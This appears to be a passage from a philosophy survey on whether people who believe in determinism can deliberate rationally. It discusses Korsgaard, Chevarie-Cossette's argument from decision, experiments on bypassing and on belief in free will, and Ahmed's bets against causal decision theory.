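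Korsgaard is right that thinking about the device will not help this person decide. The device will have produced whatever inclination she has, so its existence gives her no reason to work rather than shop. But she can leave a belief out of her deliberation without assuming its opposite, just as someone adding up a restaurant bill on a Tuesday can ignore the day without assuming that it is some other day. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* takes Korsgaard's point to be that determinism is "moot" for deliberation. A determinist can accept this without pretending to have any freedom that determinism excludes.

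The example also depends on how the device works. If it might paralyse her legs on the way to the shops, she should consider that before setting out. She can safely ignore the programming only because she expects to do whatever she decides to do, the condition compatibilists call deliberative efficacy.

### Two standpoints and one believer

Korsgaard distinguishes two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, we explain and predict what people do, and a choice may look like the result of whichever desire is strongest. From the practical standpoint, we decide what to do, and we seem to ourselves to be choosing which desire to act on. According to *Agency and Responsibility*, Korsgaard thinks we must regard ourselves as unmoved movers in order to choose at all, but she does not think agency depends on whether our choices really are uncaused.

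Assigning the belief in freedom to the practical standpoint and the belief in determinism to the theoretical one does not remove the conflict between them, because the same person occupies both standpoints. Nelkin has criticised the reading of Kant that separates the beliefs in this way. A person who believes from one standpoint that nothing determines her choice, and from the other that something does, has contradictory beliefs. Similarly, an accountant who believes that a company is solvent when he talks to its investors, and insolvent when he does its books, is inconsistent even if he keeps the two activities apart. A deliberator could not keep her standpoints apart for long anyway, since she decides what to wear partly by predicting the weather.

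A defender of the two standpoints could reply that the practical attitude is not a belief, but would then have to explain what kind of attitude it is and when it is reasonable to adopt it.

Strawson interprets Kant differently. He thinks Kant held that rational, self-conscious beings cannot help regarding themselves as free, and that they are free partly because they do so. He compares this to a prize draw in which a person wins only if she holds a prime-numbered ticket and believes that she has won. Kant derived the belief in freedom from our awareness of the moral law, but Strawson thinks a being with no moral ideas could acquire it just by repeatedly having to choose between two things it badly wanted. This interpretation does not help the determinist, because it implies that she really believes she is free. If that freedom excludes determinism, van Inwagen can again accuse her of contradicting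 herself.

Strawson distinguishes the view he attributes to Kant from "as if" theories, which suggest that we could choose whether to adopt freedom as a principle for living. He expects people who hold that view to despise such theories, much as Henry Sidgwick despised the proposal that we should regard our duties as if God had commanded them. Sidgwick could conceive of believing something for practical purposes, when he saw no ground for thinking it true, only as "a momentary half-wilful irrationality". This complaint is reasonable against someone who tries to *believe* in her freedom just while she is deciding, but it has much less force against someone who relies on an assumption she knows she does not believe.

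### Acceptance and its limits

People often plan on assumptions they don't believe. Suppose a woman has to cross a border to catch a train. She expects the queue to take ten minutes, but she assumes an hour when deciding what time to leave home. If a friend offered her a bet on the length of the queue, she would use her ten-minute estimate.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, whereas belief does not vary in this way. A person may accept things she does not believe and disregard some of her beliefs. Bratman denies that acceptance is just supposition or pretence. In an example that Chevarie-Cossette borrows from him, a man supposes that he has a million dollars and concludes that he would then invest it, but he does not call his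 broker. The woman with a train to catch, by contrast, acts on what she accepts and leaves home early.

Chevarie-Cossette calls propositions "provisions" when we assume them for practical purposes without believing them. For example, James assumes that Oxford Street is open when he walks to work that way. Larger decisions depend on provisions too. A couple deciding to have children may assume that they will both be alive in twenty years, even if they have no belief about when they will die. Their decision is not conditional on living that long, unlike someone's decision to go to the pub if he finishes his work.

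This account avoids some needlessly strict limits on what we can decide. Deciding only to attempt things, and hoping to succeed, would still not give us full control, since someone who has decided to try to run may forget or fall asleep. The Stoics Cleanthes and Chrysippus might seem to support that limit, because they held that walking really happens in the soul. Allowing only decisions that depend on what we know would also be too strict, because we can decide to go to a dinner next weekend without knowing that we will be well enough.

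There still have to be limits on what an agent may assume. James cannot rationally decide to buy a yacht on the assumption that he will win the lottery. Chevarie-Cossette holds that people should not assume the opposite of what they reasonably believe. James may therefore assume that Oxford Street is open if he has no view about it, but not if he has good reason to believe that it is closed. Similarly, someone who is undecided about leeway may assume that all her options are open, but a reasonable leeway sceptic may not, because she believes that all but one are closed.

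The woman at the border seems to be a counterexample to this limit, since she reasonably believes that the queue will take ten minutes and assumes that it will take an hour. Chevarie-Cossette could say that she assumes only that it *might* take an hour, but the woman subtracts a whole hour when she works out when to leave. A better explanation is that her assumption is reasonable because her plan will work even if the assumption is false. James's plan will fail if he assumes that a closed street is open. The leeway sceptic is more like the woman. If the sceptic assumes that she can run and that she can swim, and is wrong about one of them, she will still do whichever she decides to do.

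(Bratman also thinks that what we may reasonably assume depends on what is at stake, which might excuse Nielsen's climber.)

### The argument from decision

Chevarie-Cossette does not rely only on his limit on assumptions. He also argues that the leeway sceptic is in trouble because deliberation aims at a decision:

1. If a leeway sceptic deliberates rationally about whether to do A or B, she can rationally decide to do A or to do B.
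2. If she can rationally decide to do A or to do B, she does not believe that there is one of them she cannot do, unless "can" has the conditional sense.
3. If "can" has the conditional sense, leeway scepticism is false.
4. So leeway sceptics cannot deliberate rationally, unless leeway scepticism is false.

The first premise depends on the idea that limits on what we can decide also limit what we can deliberate about. Nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to master Russian or Japanese this weekend, because nobody can rationally decide to do either. Chevarie-Cossette credits Nelkin with an objection. Suppose Sophie is deliberating about which of her children to save, and realises partway through that she will be unable to decide. Her deliberation until then was not irrational, because she reasonably assumed that she could decide. Chevarie-Cossette therefore restricts the premise to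 people who ought to know that they cannot rationally decide, and adds that sceptics ought to know this after reading his paper.

To support the second premise, Chevarie-Cossette starts with the simpler principle that a person cannot rationally decide to do something she believes she cannot do. It would be very odd to decide, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot", or to tell a friend, "I cannot help you, but I promise I will." He compares these to remarks like "It's raining but I don't know it", which are strange although they could be true.

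Chevarie-Cossette explains the oddity by what decisions and promises are for. Someone who never decided anything in advance could not plan, and someone who never made promises could not coordinate with others. She might tell a friend that she would like to meet at ten tomorrow, but the friend could not count on her being there. A decision to do what one believes impossible is useless for planning. He thinks a decision to do what one believes may well be impossible is nearly as useless, and this is how he gets from the simpler principle to the second premise.

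### Beau at the cinema

Beau knows that either *Isle of Dogs* or *The Square* is no longer showing. He can still sensibly try to find out which film is showing, decide which box office to try first, or consider which film he would see if both were available. He can even predict which he will pick. He may suspect that he will follow the critics out of snobbery and choose *The Square*.

But he cannot rationally decide to see *The Square*, because for all he knows it is the film that has gone. If he promised to meet a friend there after the film, she would be unwise to rely on him. The same is true of *Isle of Dogs*. Since he cannot rationally decide on either film, he cannot rationally deliberate about which to see.

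Beau's case fits the argument from decision well, but deliberative efficacy also explains it. He cannot count on seeing *The Square* if he decides to, which is enough to make the decision useless for planning. To show that the sceptic is irrational too, Chevarie-Cossette needs a case in which the decision would take effect.

### Skye's run

Skye, a leeway sceptic, is deciding whether to run or swim. She believes that she cannot do one of them, but she does not know which. Chevarie-Cossette admits that she is better placed than Beau, because she could rationally promise to go for a run and plan accordingly. He thinks this is only because, once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will, and so infer that she is able to run and was never able to swim.

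He objects to the order of these steps. Skye first decides to run, then comes to believe that she will, and only then concludes that she can. Before she reaches that conclusion, she has already decided to do something that, from her own point of view, she may well be unable to do. Someone who believes in leeway is never in this position, because he believes or assumes from the start that he can do either.

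The interval is at most a slight defect. Anyone who learns something new needs a moment to draw the consequences. A woman who has just sold her car may go on thinking of it as hers for a second or two, but that doesn't make the sale irrational. Chevarie-Cossette allows that sceptics might disregard such short lapses, so he gives an example of a longer one. Skye decides to visit her mother in a fortnight, but for a week she suspects that she will not go. As a sceptic, she must then also suspect that she *cannot* go, whereas a non-sceptic with the same suspicion can still firmly believe that he can. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that sceptics must regard their decisions as almost irrevocable, or else deliberate irrationally.

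This is a better objection, but it is unclear what goes wrong with Skye's planning. Suppose she suspects that she will not go because she has put off her last three visits. She could ask her brother to remind her, or buy a non-refundable ticket. If she suspected a rail strike instead, she would look for a coach. As a sceptic, she would say in both cases that she may be unable to go, yet she can tell the cases apart and plan for each. A non-sceptic with the same suspicions would do the same. Chevarie-Cossette defended his principle about decisions by pointing out that decisions help us plan, so Skye's decision should be acceptable if it helps her plan as well as other people's decisions help them.

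His explanation of why Skye can promise to run also relies on deliberative efficacy. She can predict that she will run because she expects to do what she has decided. Beau cannot make the corresponding prediction about *The Square*. Skye's beliefs about leeway become relevant only afterwards, when she infers that running must have been the option open to her.

Chevarie-Cossette also thinks that Skye cannot avoid the problem by deliberating about what to *try* to do, because a leeway sceptic believes that nobody can even try to do otherwise. Tony Honoré suggested that people who held such a view should come to see deciding as more like "becoming aware of our intention". But sometimes we have no intention to become aware of, and have to form one. This objection seems right, since Skye may know everything about her own mind and still need to choose between running and swimming.

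### Does deliberation use a different "can"?

A sceptic may say that "I shall swim, though I cannot" sounds absurd only because the decision would have no effect. Chevarie-Cossette replies that the sceptic has then adopted the conditional account of "can", on which "I can swim" means "I would swim if I decided to". She assumes that she can swim in this sense when she assumes that she would swim if she decided to. But in this sense people can often do otherwise. Chevarie-Cossette wrote his paper, but would not have written it if he had decided not to. So if the conditional account is correct, leeway scepticism is false, as his third premise states.

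The sceptic's obvious reply is that people have alternatives in the conditional sense, which they need for deliberation, but not in the sense that responsibility requires. Dennett accepts that "can" has more than one sense here, but Anthony Kenny and van Inwagen do not. Nelkin suggests several times that the alternatives relevant to deliberation might differ from those relevant to freedom, although Chevarie-Cossette thinks her concluding remarks connect the two.

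Chevarie-Cossette calls the distinction ad hoc, but he makes a similar one himself. He notes that "I shall, but I cannot" is not paradoxical if "cannot" means only that a rule forbids the act. So people can rationally decide to do what they "cannot" do in at least one sense of the word, and the sceptic may ask whether her own sense is another. Suppose Skye says, "I shall run, though something has already ruled out either my running or my swimming." This is strange but not absurd. It would be absurd for her to say that she will run although something has ruled out her *running*, but that is because ruling out her running implies that she will not run.

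He also argues that the two senses must be the same because deliberating and deciding are the clearest ways we exercise our freedom. This does not follow. A woman driving to work exercises both her skill and her legal right to drive, yet "she can drive" may refer to either. His further example, "I am not free to swim this afternoon, but I shall", sounds paradoxical, but people who say they are not free to swim usually mean that they have an appointment or that the pool is shut. The example therefore tells us little about metaphysical freedom.

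The argument gives sceptics some reason to specify what they deny. Sceptics who claim that nobody can do otherwise in *any* sense will find it hard to explain why Skye may plan her run. If they grant the conditional sense, they have to qualify their scepticism, and on some uses of the word "leeway" they are no longer leeway sceptics. That may matter little to them if their real concern is responsibility. They can agree that a thief would have left the money alone if he had decided to, and still deny that this is enough for him to deserve blame.

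### The later version

In a later handbook chapter, *Deliberation and the Possibility of Skepticism*, Chevarie-Cossette formulates the principle so that a person deliberating between two incompatible acts must presume that each is available, but need not believe it. On this principle, the sceptic must presume something that contradicts her doctrine every time she deliberates.

He defends this principle with two versions of Beau's example, one in which the filmgoer knows which film is not showing and one in which he does not. A purely epistemic principle fails in the second version, as it does for the man in van Inwagen's room. The new principle explains both versions, because the filmgoer cannot presume that both films are showing.

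The sceptic's alternative is to presume only that she would do whatever she decided to do. Chevarie-Cossette argues that this faces the same problems as the conditional account of "can", such as the case of a golfer who can hole a putt but may miss it. If philosophers can solve these problems, the argument goes, people can do otherwise and scepticism is false. If they cannot, the sceptic's alternative fails.

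The dilemma does not settle the matter, because a condition on deliberation does not have to define what "can" means. The sceptic could require only that deliberators be confident enough, for each option, that they would carry it out if they chose it, and she could add further conditions. Chevarie-Cossette considers a rule that excludes acts the agent will very probably not do, and rejects it with the example of Mike, a police officer who has taken bribes throughout his career. Mike can deliberate about refusing the next bribe although he will probably accept it. This is a good objection to that rule, but not to a condition about what would happen if he chose to refuse, because Mike can be almost certain that he would then refuse.

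Chevarie-Cossette has changed his mind in two respects since the article. He used to think people who are still "on the fence" after weighing their reasons show that practical deliberation differs from theoretical deliberation. He now suspects that they may just be repeating their reasoning or being indecisive. So he argues that even if deliberation were only a matter of finding the best means to an end, the sceptic would still have a problem. Someone planning a trip from Europe to Australia must exclude flying there by military jet, however fast, because she has to choose among means she presumes are available to her.

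He also now accepts that sceptics can deliberate rationally if they abandon their doctrine first, even if abandoning it is irrational. But they still cannot deliberate *as* sceptics. This resembles Korsgaard's advice to ignore the device, but Chevarie-Cossette thinks it would be an unsatisfactory way for most sceptics to live. The sceptics he has in mind want us to give up blame and reform punishment, so they need their doctrine when they decide what to do. If they cannot hold it while deciding, he thinks other people may reasonably dismiss it. They could argue, for instance, that Myanmar's military rulers are responsible for atrocities, so responsibility exists and the sceptic must have made a mistake somewhere. He admits that this gives the sceptic herself no reason to believe that anyone is free.

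A sceptic deciding how to vote on a prison reform needs part of her doctrine, since her reason for supporting the reform may be that nobody deserves to suffer for what they have done. But Chevarie-Cossette himself notes that many present-day sceptics do not explicitly base their view of responsibility on a lack of leeway. Caruso, for example, bases his on the claim that nobody is the ultimate source of their acts. A sceptic who shares his view can use the premise about desert while she deliberates, and still presume that she will vote whichever way she decides.

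## Do people who are told that determinism is true deliberate differently?

Levy thinks compatibilists must show both that a determinist's beliefs are consistent and that she can deliberate without great psychological strain. A belief can be consistent with an activity and still make it harder. A surgeon who believes that one patient in twenty dies during a certain operation can consistently go ahead with it, but the belief may make her hands shake. How much strain a belief causes depends partly on the people who hold it, so experiments can help show whether determinists can deliberate without great strain.

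### What people take determinism to mean

Someone who hears that determinism is true may think this means her decisions make no difference to what she does. She would then have good reason to stop deliberating, but only because she had confused determinism with fatalism. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call this mistake "bypassing", because it implies that the causes of a person's actions bypass her thoughts and wishes. In *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, they argue that it explains why many people deny that anyone in a deterministic world could be free or morally responsible.

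Rose and Nichols's *The Lesson of Bypassing* describes a later experiment by Murray and Nahmias. Each participant read one of two descriptions of a deterministic universe. In one, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. In the other, a universe starts again and again from the same conditions with the same laws, and people make the same decisions every time. Participants then used a six-point scale to rate statements about people in that universe. Three statements were about free will, moral responsibility and blame, and four were about bypassing, such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing".

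The more participants agreed with the bypassing statements, the less they agreed that people could be free and responsible (a correlation of −0.73). The two descriptions also led to different judgements about freedom and responsibility, but this difference disappeared once Murray and Nahmias controlled for the bypassing answers. They concluded that bypassing judgements had caused most of the difference.

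One of their four statements, that a person has no control over what she does, is a poor test of misunderstanding, because Pećnjak and Anić would agree with it and they are not fatalists. But when Rose and Nichols used the same four statements, the answers were so closely related that leaving this one out would probably have changed little.

Rose and Nichols object that the statistical method assumes which judgement causes the other. We can predict from wet roads that it has been raining, but wet roads don't cause rain. Similarly, people may first judge that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, and then infer that decisions there have no effect. Murray and Nahmias tested this reverse order and told Rose and Nichols that it also fitted their data.

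Rose and Nichols tested the two explanations in a study with a final sample of 60 people. All of them read about a deterministic universe and about one in which everything except human decisions is determined. Some then answered questions about the first universe and the rest about the second. A computer search found that a causal model with the reverse order fit the answers best. This is weak support, because 60 people is a small sample for such a search. Every participant also answered the moral responsibility question first, which may have encouraged them to keep their later answers consistent with that answer.

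People seem to make the mistake only about some things. They tend to say that even in a deterministic universe, whether a volcano erupts depends on the physical processes before it. Joshua Knobe found that they also think computers' programs and data would still affect what the computers do. In a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, Knobe adds that people think someone in such a universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. He thinks they understand the story and believe that determinism would destroy ordinary human agency.

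Knobe may be right about what people believe, but for Levy's purposes the belief causes the same trouble whether or not it comes from a misreading. A woman who applied it to herself would expect her decision to skip the ice cream to have no effect, so she would see little point in making it. Compatibilists would first have to persuade her that her decision can make a difference even if the past determined it. The participants, however, were judging people in an imaginary universe, and they might think differently about their own decisions if they came to believe the real universe is deterministic.

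People also misunderstand determinism in the opposite way, by bringing undetermined events into a deterministic story. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues call this "intrusion" and tested for it in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono (2026) summarise the results in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* Participants who had passed a simple comprehension test rated four statements expressing bypassing, fatalism or intrusion. About 95 per cent of those who rated the bypassing statements agreed with at least one, compared with about 95 per cent for fatalism and two-thirds for intrusion.

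These figures may exaggerate the confusion, since people were counted as confused if they misread a single statement. Even so, it is doubtful that people who are told determinism is true come to believe it. Some may instead conclude that their decisions are useless. Others may still assume that people can depart from what the past has fixed, and if they deliberate comfortably, that isn't evidence about how determinists deliberate.

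### What choosing feels like

Even someone who understands determinism might feel some strain if her experience contradicted it whenever she made a choice. Searle claims that when we act, we sense that we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. John Stuart Mill held instead that when we imagine having acted differently, we always imagine some difference in what we knew or wanted.

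In 2004 Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates to imagine or recall a hard decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise". About two-thirds said they meant they could have done so only if something had been different, such as their desires, while about a third meant even if everything had been the same.

In *Phenomenal Abilities*, Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) object that these choices were difficult and in the past. According to legend, Martin Luther said he could do no other than stand by his writings. He may have meant that only different reasons would have changed his mind, and still felt that the choice was up to him.

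Deery and colleagues therefore asked people about simpler choices as they faced them. In one study, participants chose which of two charities for endangered trees would receive a real fifty-cent donation. Nearly all agreed that it felt as if they could choose either. The researchers then taught them about determinism under the name "causal completeness", corrected their mistakes, and asked how strongly they agreed that, if causal completeness is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently. The 37 people who reached this question gave an average answer of 5.78 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.60 when the choice was imaginary, and 5.85 when one of the charities helped children with cancer.

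Another study compared this feeling with uncertainty. Participants chose between two buttons, one of which would earn them a five-cent bonus. Those who had said it felt as if they could choose either button averaged 5.34 when asked whether determinism meant that they couldn't have chosen differently. Others, who had said they didn't know which button carried the bonus, averaged 2.66 when asked whether determinism meant that they had known all along. Deery and colleagues conclude that people think determinism conflicts with their sense of being able to choose, but not with their ignorance.

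The comparison does not count against the epistemic accounts of Kapitan and Pereboom, which say that a deliberator is uncertain which button she will choose. As Honma and colleagues point out, the comparison instead concerns ignorance of which button carries the bonus. They also worry that learning about determinism just before the final question may have changed how participants remembered their choice.

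The check for fatalism was also less thorough than it looks. Deery and colleagues asked participants whether, according to causal completeness, Mount St Helens would have erupted even without the earthquake that caused it. About 21 per cent wrongly said yes at first, and fewer than 3 per cent still did after correction. But people are much less likely to make this mistake about volcanoes than about human decisions, which the question did not cover.

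Participants may also have misdescribed their experience. Terence Horgan, whom Honma and colleagues discuss, suggests that when people don't experience a choice as determined, they mistake this for experiencing it as not determined. Kapitan drew the same distinction for beliefs when he argued that a deliberator may have no belief about whether her act is determined.

If Deery and colleagues are right that choosing feels undetermined, however, a determinist would regard part of her experience as misleading whenever she chose. This need not trouble her much, just as people are not troubled when a straight stick looks bent in water. She would not be contradicting herself either, because she need not believe everything that seems true to her. To use the feeling as support for the belief-in-ability thesis, a critic would have to show that deliberators must trust it.

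### Reading that free will is an illusion

Other psychologists have tried to change people's beliefs about free will and then observed how they behaved. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, a review by Genschow and colleagues (2022), traces this research to Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler. In 2008, they gave some participants a passage in which Francis Crick argues against free will, and gave others a different passage from the same book. Those who read the argument were more willing to cheat on a test. Over the following decade, researchers reported that similar texts made people less helpful, more aggressive and more inclined to conform. But several attempts to repeat the main findings failed.

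Genschow, Schooler and colleagues combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the materials lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. Both changes are small. The first would move a person from the middle of a group of a hundred to about 39th from the bottom. The drop in belief in free will was smaller when researchers measured it after another task (0.21) than straight away (0.38).

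Genschow and colleagues found no reliable effect on behaviour. Across 23 experiments, reading arguments against free will seemed to increase antisocial behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations, but mainly because of small studies. When the researchers corrected for the bias that small studies introduce, the estimate fell to zero. The separate effects on cheating, conformity and punishment were not statistically significant even before correction. The researchers point out that this lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no effect.

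### Counterfactual thinking and self-control

None of the published experiments that Genschow and colleagues list directly measured how people weigh their options. Perhaps the closest are two experiments from 2015 by Alquist and colleagues, who reported that reading material against free will reduced counterfactual thinking, or imagining how things might have gone differently. Deliberation involves similar thinking about the future. A woman choosing between two jobs would deliberate badly if she stopped imagining what would happen if she took one of them.

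Other researchers reported effects on self-control, learning, and how the brain prepares or holds back movements. Genschow and colleagues had too few data to assess counterfactual thinking or these brain processes separately, and they mention that one of the brain effects has since failed to replicate. Since the early findings on cheating did not hold up well, two positive experiments on counterfactual thinking are weak evidence.

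There is more evidence about conformity, which might increase if people thought less for themselves. The average effect on conformity was 0.90 standard deviations in published experiments but only 0.04 in unpublished ones. In a separate study, reading a text against free will weakened professional judges' belief in free will but did not change their judgements. This is mildly encouraging for compatibilists, since judges deliberate as part of their job, but the study examined what they decided, not how they reached their decisions.

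Even a reliable drop in counterfactual thinking would not show that determinism discourages it. A determinist can consistently think that she would have arrived on time if she had caught the earlier train. The materials in these experiments also slightly increased belief in fate, so participants may have thought less about alternatives because they had become more fatalistic.

### Brief changes and settled beliefs

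These effects would be difficult to apply to a determinist like Caruso, who has thought about the view at length. The participants spent a few minutes on a text or some statements and then answered a questionnaire a little differently. A new belief might unsettle people at first and stop troubling them once they are used to it. But Genschow and colleagues allow that repeated exposure might have effects that a single text does not.

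A better experiment would recruit people who already understand and accept determinism and remind half of them of it just before a real choice. Researchers could record how long participants compared the options, how well they remembered the reasons on each side, and how hard they found it to decide. Neither Genschow and colleagues nor Honma and colleagues describe such an experiment.

Such an experiment would help answer Levy, but it could not settle van Inwagen's charge of inconsistency. Van Inwagen already accepts that determinists deliberate, so finding that they deliberate well would not refute him. If they deliberated badly, their beliefs might still be consistent and merely discouraging.

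For now, determinists' own reports are probably the most direct evidence of whether their belief makes deliberation difficult. Caruso would probably have noticed if believing in determinism had made it hard to choose his clothes. But that was an easy choice, and the belief might cause more difficulty for a determinist trying to give up smoking.

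## How should a believer in determinism value an option that the past may exclude?

A determinist who can deliberate consistently and without strain still has to compare her options. When she chooses between a blue shirt and a white one, she asks what would happen if she wore each. Suppose she will wear the blue one. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail this, so any possible situation in which she wears the white one has a different past or different laws. When she imagines wearing the white shirt, should she change the past or the laws?

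The standard answer, from David Lewis, is that the agent should imagine taking the option with the past unchanged until just before her choice. She should then suppose a small violation of the actual laws, such as a neuron firing in her brain that did not in fact fire. After this "small miracle", events follow the laws again. Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman instead keep the laws and let the past differ. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) reports that Dorr thinks the differences would be small and very specific, such as the exact arrangement of some atoms. He does not find it absurd to say that those atoms would have been arranged differently if the agent had chosen a different shirt.

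The two methods agree about the shirts. If the white shirt is thinner, she would be colder in it, whether she imagines a stray neuron or a slightly different distant past. But Arif Ahmed has devised two bets whose payoffs depend on the laws or the past, and the choice of method matters a great deal for them.

Ahmed argues against causal decision theory, which scores an act by the value of what it would bring about, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is. The theory gives no weight to what the act would merely indicate about things she cannot influence.

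### Betting on the laws

The first bet comes from *Causal Decision Theory* (Ahmed 2013). A scientist is finishing a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. She has only the conclusion left to write, and it must either affirm or deny L. She cares only about truth, so asserting a truth is worth 1 to her and asserting a falsehood is worth 0. In Ahmed's version her confidence in L is just short of certainty, which we can set at 99 per cent.

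The obvious way to score her options is to treat the truth of L as fixed whatever she writes. Affirming L then scores 0.99 and denying it scores 0.01.

Lewis's method gives a different result. Let *p* be her credence that L is true and she will affirm it. Her credence that L is true and she will deny it is then 0.99 − *p*, and her credence that L is false is 0.01.

| Situation | Her credence | Payoff if she affirms L | Payoff if she denies L |
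|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will affirm it | *p* | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.99 − *p* | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the surprising entries. Suppose L is true and she will affirm it. L and the past then entail that she affirms it, so if she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred. A miracle is incompatible with L, so L would have been false and her denial would have been true. Now suppose L is true and she will deny it. If she had affirmed it, L would again have been false, and she would have gained nothing by affirming it.

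Affirming L therefore scores *p* and denying it scores *p* + 0.01, so denying it is better by 0.01 whatever she expects to do. If she is sure she will affirm L, affirming scores 0.99 and denying scores 1. If she is sure she will deny it, affirming scores 0 and denying scores 0.01.

The last row assumes that if L is false, it would still be false whichever she wrote. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), thinks this should hold in almost all such situations. In his own argument, Ahmed doesn't make this assumption and reaches a slightly weaker conclusion. He shows that if she would win by affirming L, she would also win by denying it. Denying L therefore scores at least as high as affirming it, and causal decision theory permits her to deny a theory she is almost certain is true.

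The result depends on letting the laws, which the scientist is betting on, vary with her choice. She does not believe she can cause the laws to be different, yet on Lewis's method they would have been different if she had written the other conclusion.

### Betting on the past

Ahmed presents the second bet in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie believes in determinism and also believes she is free to raise or lower her hand. P is the proposition that the actual laws and the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together determine that she will now lower her hand. She bets $1 on P at odds of ten to one if she raises her hand, and $10 on P at odds of one to ten if she lowers it.

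| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the state of the world ten million years ago. Whether P is true or false, she does $9 better by raising her hand. Causal decision theorists should therefore tell her to raise it, however likely she thinks P is.

But she knows that if she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1, while if she raises it, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. A bookmaker could take a dollar from her every time she followed the theory's advice. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower the hand. The causal decision theorists among them agreed, but denied that their theory recommended raising it.

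Schwarz is less sure in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*. He agrees that the scientist should affirm L, but he is inclined to think that Suzie should raise her hand. He also suspects that the bookmaker story is misleading. No bookmaker can inspect the world of ten million years ago, so he would presumably settle the bet by looking at her hand. Her winnings would then depend on what she does, not on the distant past, and causal decision theorists could tell her to lower it.

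To avoid this problem, we can leave out the bookmaker and suppose that Suzie cares about the distant past. She very much wants it to have been of the kind that leads to her lowering her hand, and she also slightly enjoys raising it. Lowering her hand would be a sign that she has what she wants most, but would not bring it about. It is much less obvious that she should give up her small pleasure for a sign. The scientist's case is therefore the stronger of Ahmed's two examples, because it is hard to see any merit in the scientist denying a theory she believes.

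### Giving up causal decision theory

Ahmed prefers evidential decision theory, which scores an act by how good it would be to learn that one will do it. This gives the answers he wants in both cases. Suzie would rather learn that she will lower her hand, since that means she wins a dollar. The scientist would rather learn that she will affirm L, because she would then very probably be saying something true.

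In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed adds that we choose between roads that were separate all along, and that it is misleading to think of decisions as forks in a road. On this view, Kapitan's hiker is choosing between whole histories of the world, which differ slightly even in the distant past.

Evidential decision theory has a well-known drawback in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that it is full, while causal decision theorists take both, because the closed box is already either full or empty and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

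Those who think taking both boxes is right will want a theory that recommends this without implying that the scientist should deny L. Dorr's method seems promising at first. If the laws would have been the same whichever answer the scientist wrote, she should affirm L. If the distant past would have been different had Suzie acted differently, Suzie should lower her hand.

Williamson and Sandgren object with a third bet. A scientist who is convinced of determinism is almost certain of H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular state, and has to affirm or deny it. On Dorr's method, if H is true and she will affirm it, H would have been false had she denied it. The reasoning about L applies to H too, so she may deny a historical claim that she has excellent reason to believe. Dorr seems only to have moved the problem from the laws to the past.

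Schwarz also objects that even if the past would have been as Suzie wants had she lowered her hand, it would not have been that way *because* she lowered it, so it is unclear why this should count in favour of lowering it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden accepts that under determinism the laws or the past would be different if we acted differently, although we cannot cause them to be different. He concludes that we should evaluate acts by what would be the case if we did them, and that causal decision theorists have been wrong to treat this as a version of their own view.

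### Are these real choices?

Some causal decision theorists reply that Suzie has no decision to make, so their theory gives her no bad advice. Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that an agent facing a predictor who cannot be wrong cannot consistently think that both actions are open to her. She must think that only one is, even if she does not know which.

This is the inconsistency argument again, and it would apply to every choice a determinist makes. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) rejects it for that reason. Suzie also seems to meet Pereboom's conditions on openness and efficacy as well as any determinist does. Anyone who thinks a determinist can deliberate about shirts has little reason to deny that Suzie can deliberate about her hand.

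James Joyce's version of the reply is more careful. He allows determinists to make ordinary decisions, because when they decide whether to take an umbrella, they need only consider whether it will rain, not whether the past has determined them to take it. But Suzie's winnings depend on what the past has determined, so she must consider it. Once she divides the possibilities in this way, each leaves her only one act, and Joyce thinks she is then finding out what she will do rather than deciding.

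It would be odd, though, if Suzie lost her power to decide just because she cared about a different fact. Sandgren and Williamson also describe a choice in which each possibility excludes only one of three acts:

| | P (excludes the first act) | Q (excludes the second act) | R (excludes the third act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second act | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third act | 10 | 10 | 0 |

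Whichever of P, Q and R is true, two acts are still open to the agent, so even Joyce should agree that the agent has a decision to make. If she thinks P very likely, ordinary causal decision theory favours the first act, because of the 100 in the top row. But P excludes the first act, so she cannot get the 100 without breaking the laws. The sensible advice is to ignore that outcome and take the second or third act. Joyce could say that the agent faces a choice between only two acts, but this would not help her choose, because she doesn't know which two.

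### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson turn this advice into a general procedure, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory.

1. For each act, the agent sets aside any outcome that she knows would break the actual laws.
2. She then adjusts her credences in the remaining possibilities for that act so that they add up to 1.
3. She scores the act in the usual causal way with these adjusted credences, and chooses an act with the highest score.

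Suzie knows that she could not lawfully raise her hand if P were true, so raising it can only lose her $1. She also could not lawfully lower it if P were false, so lowering it can only win her $1. She should therefore lower her hand.

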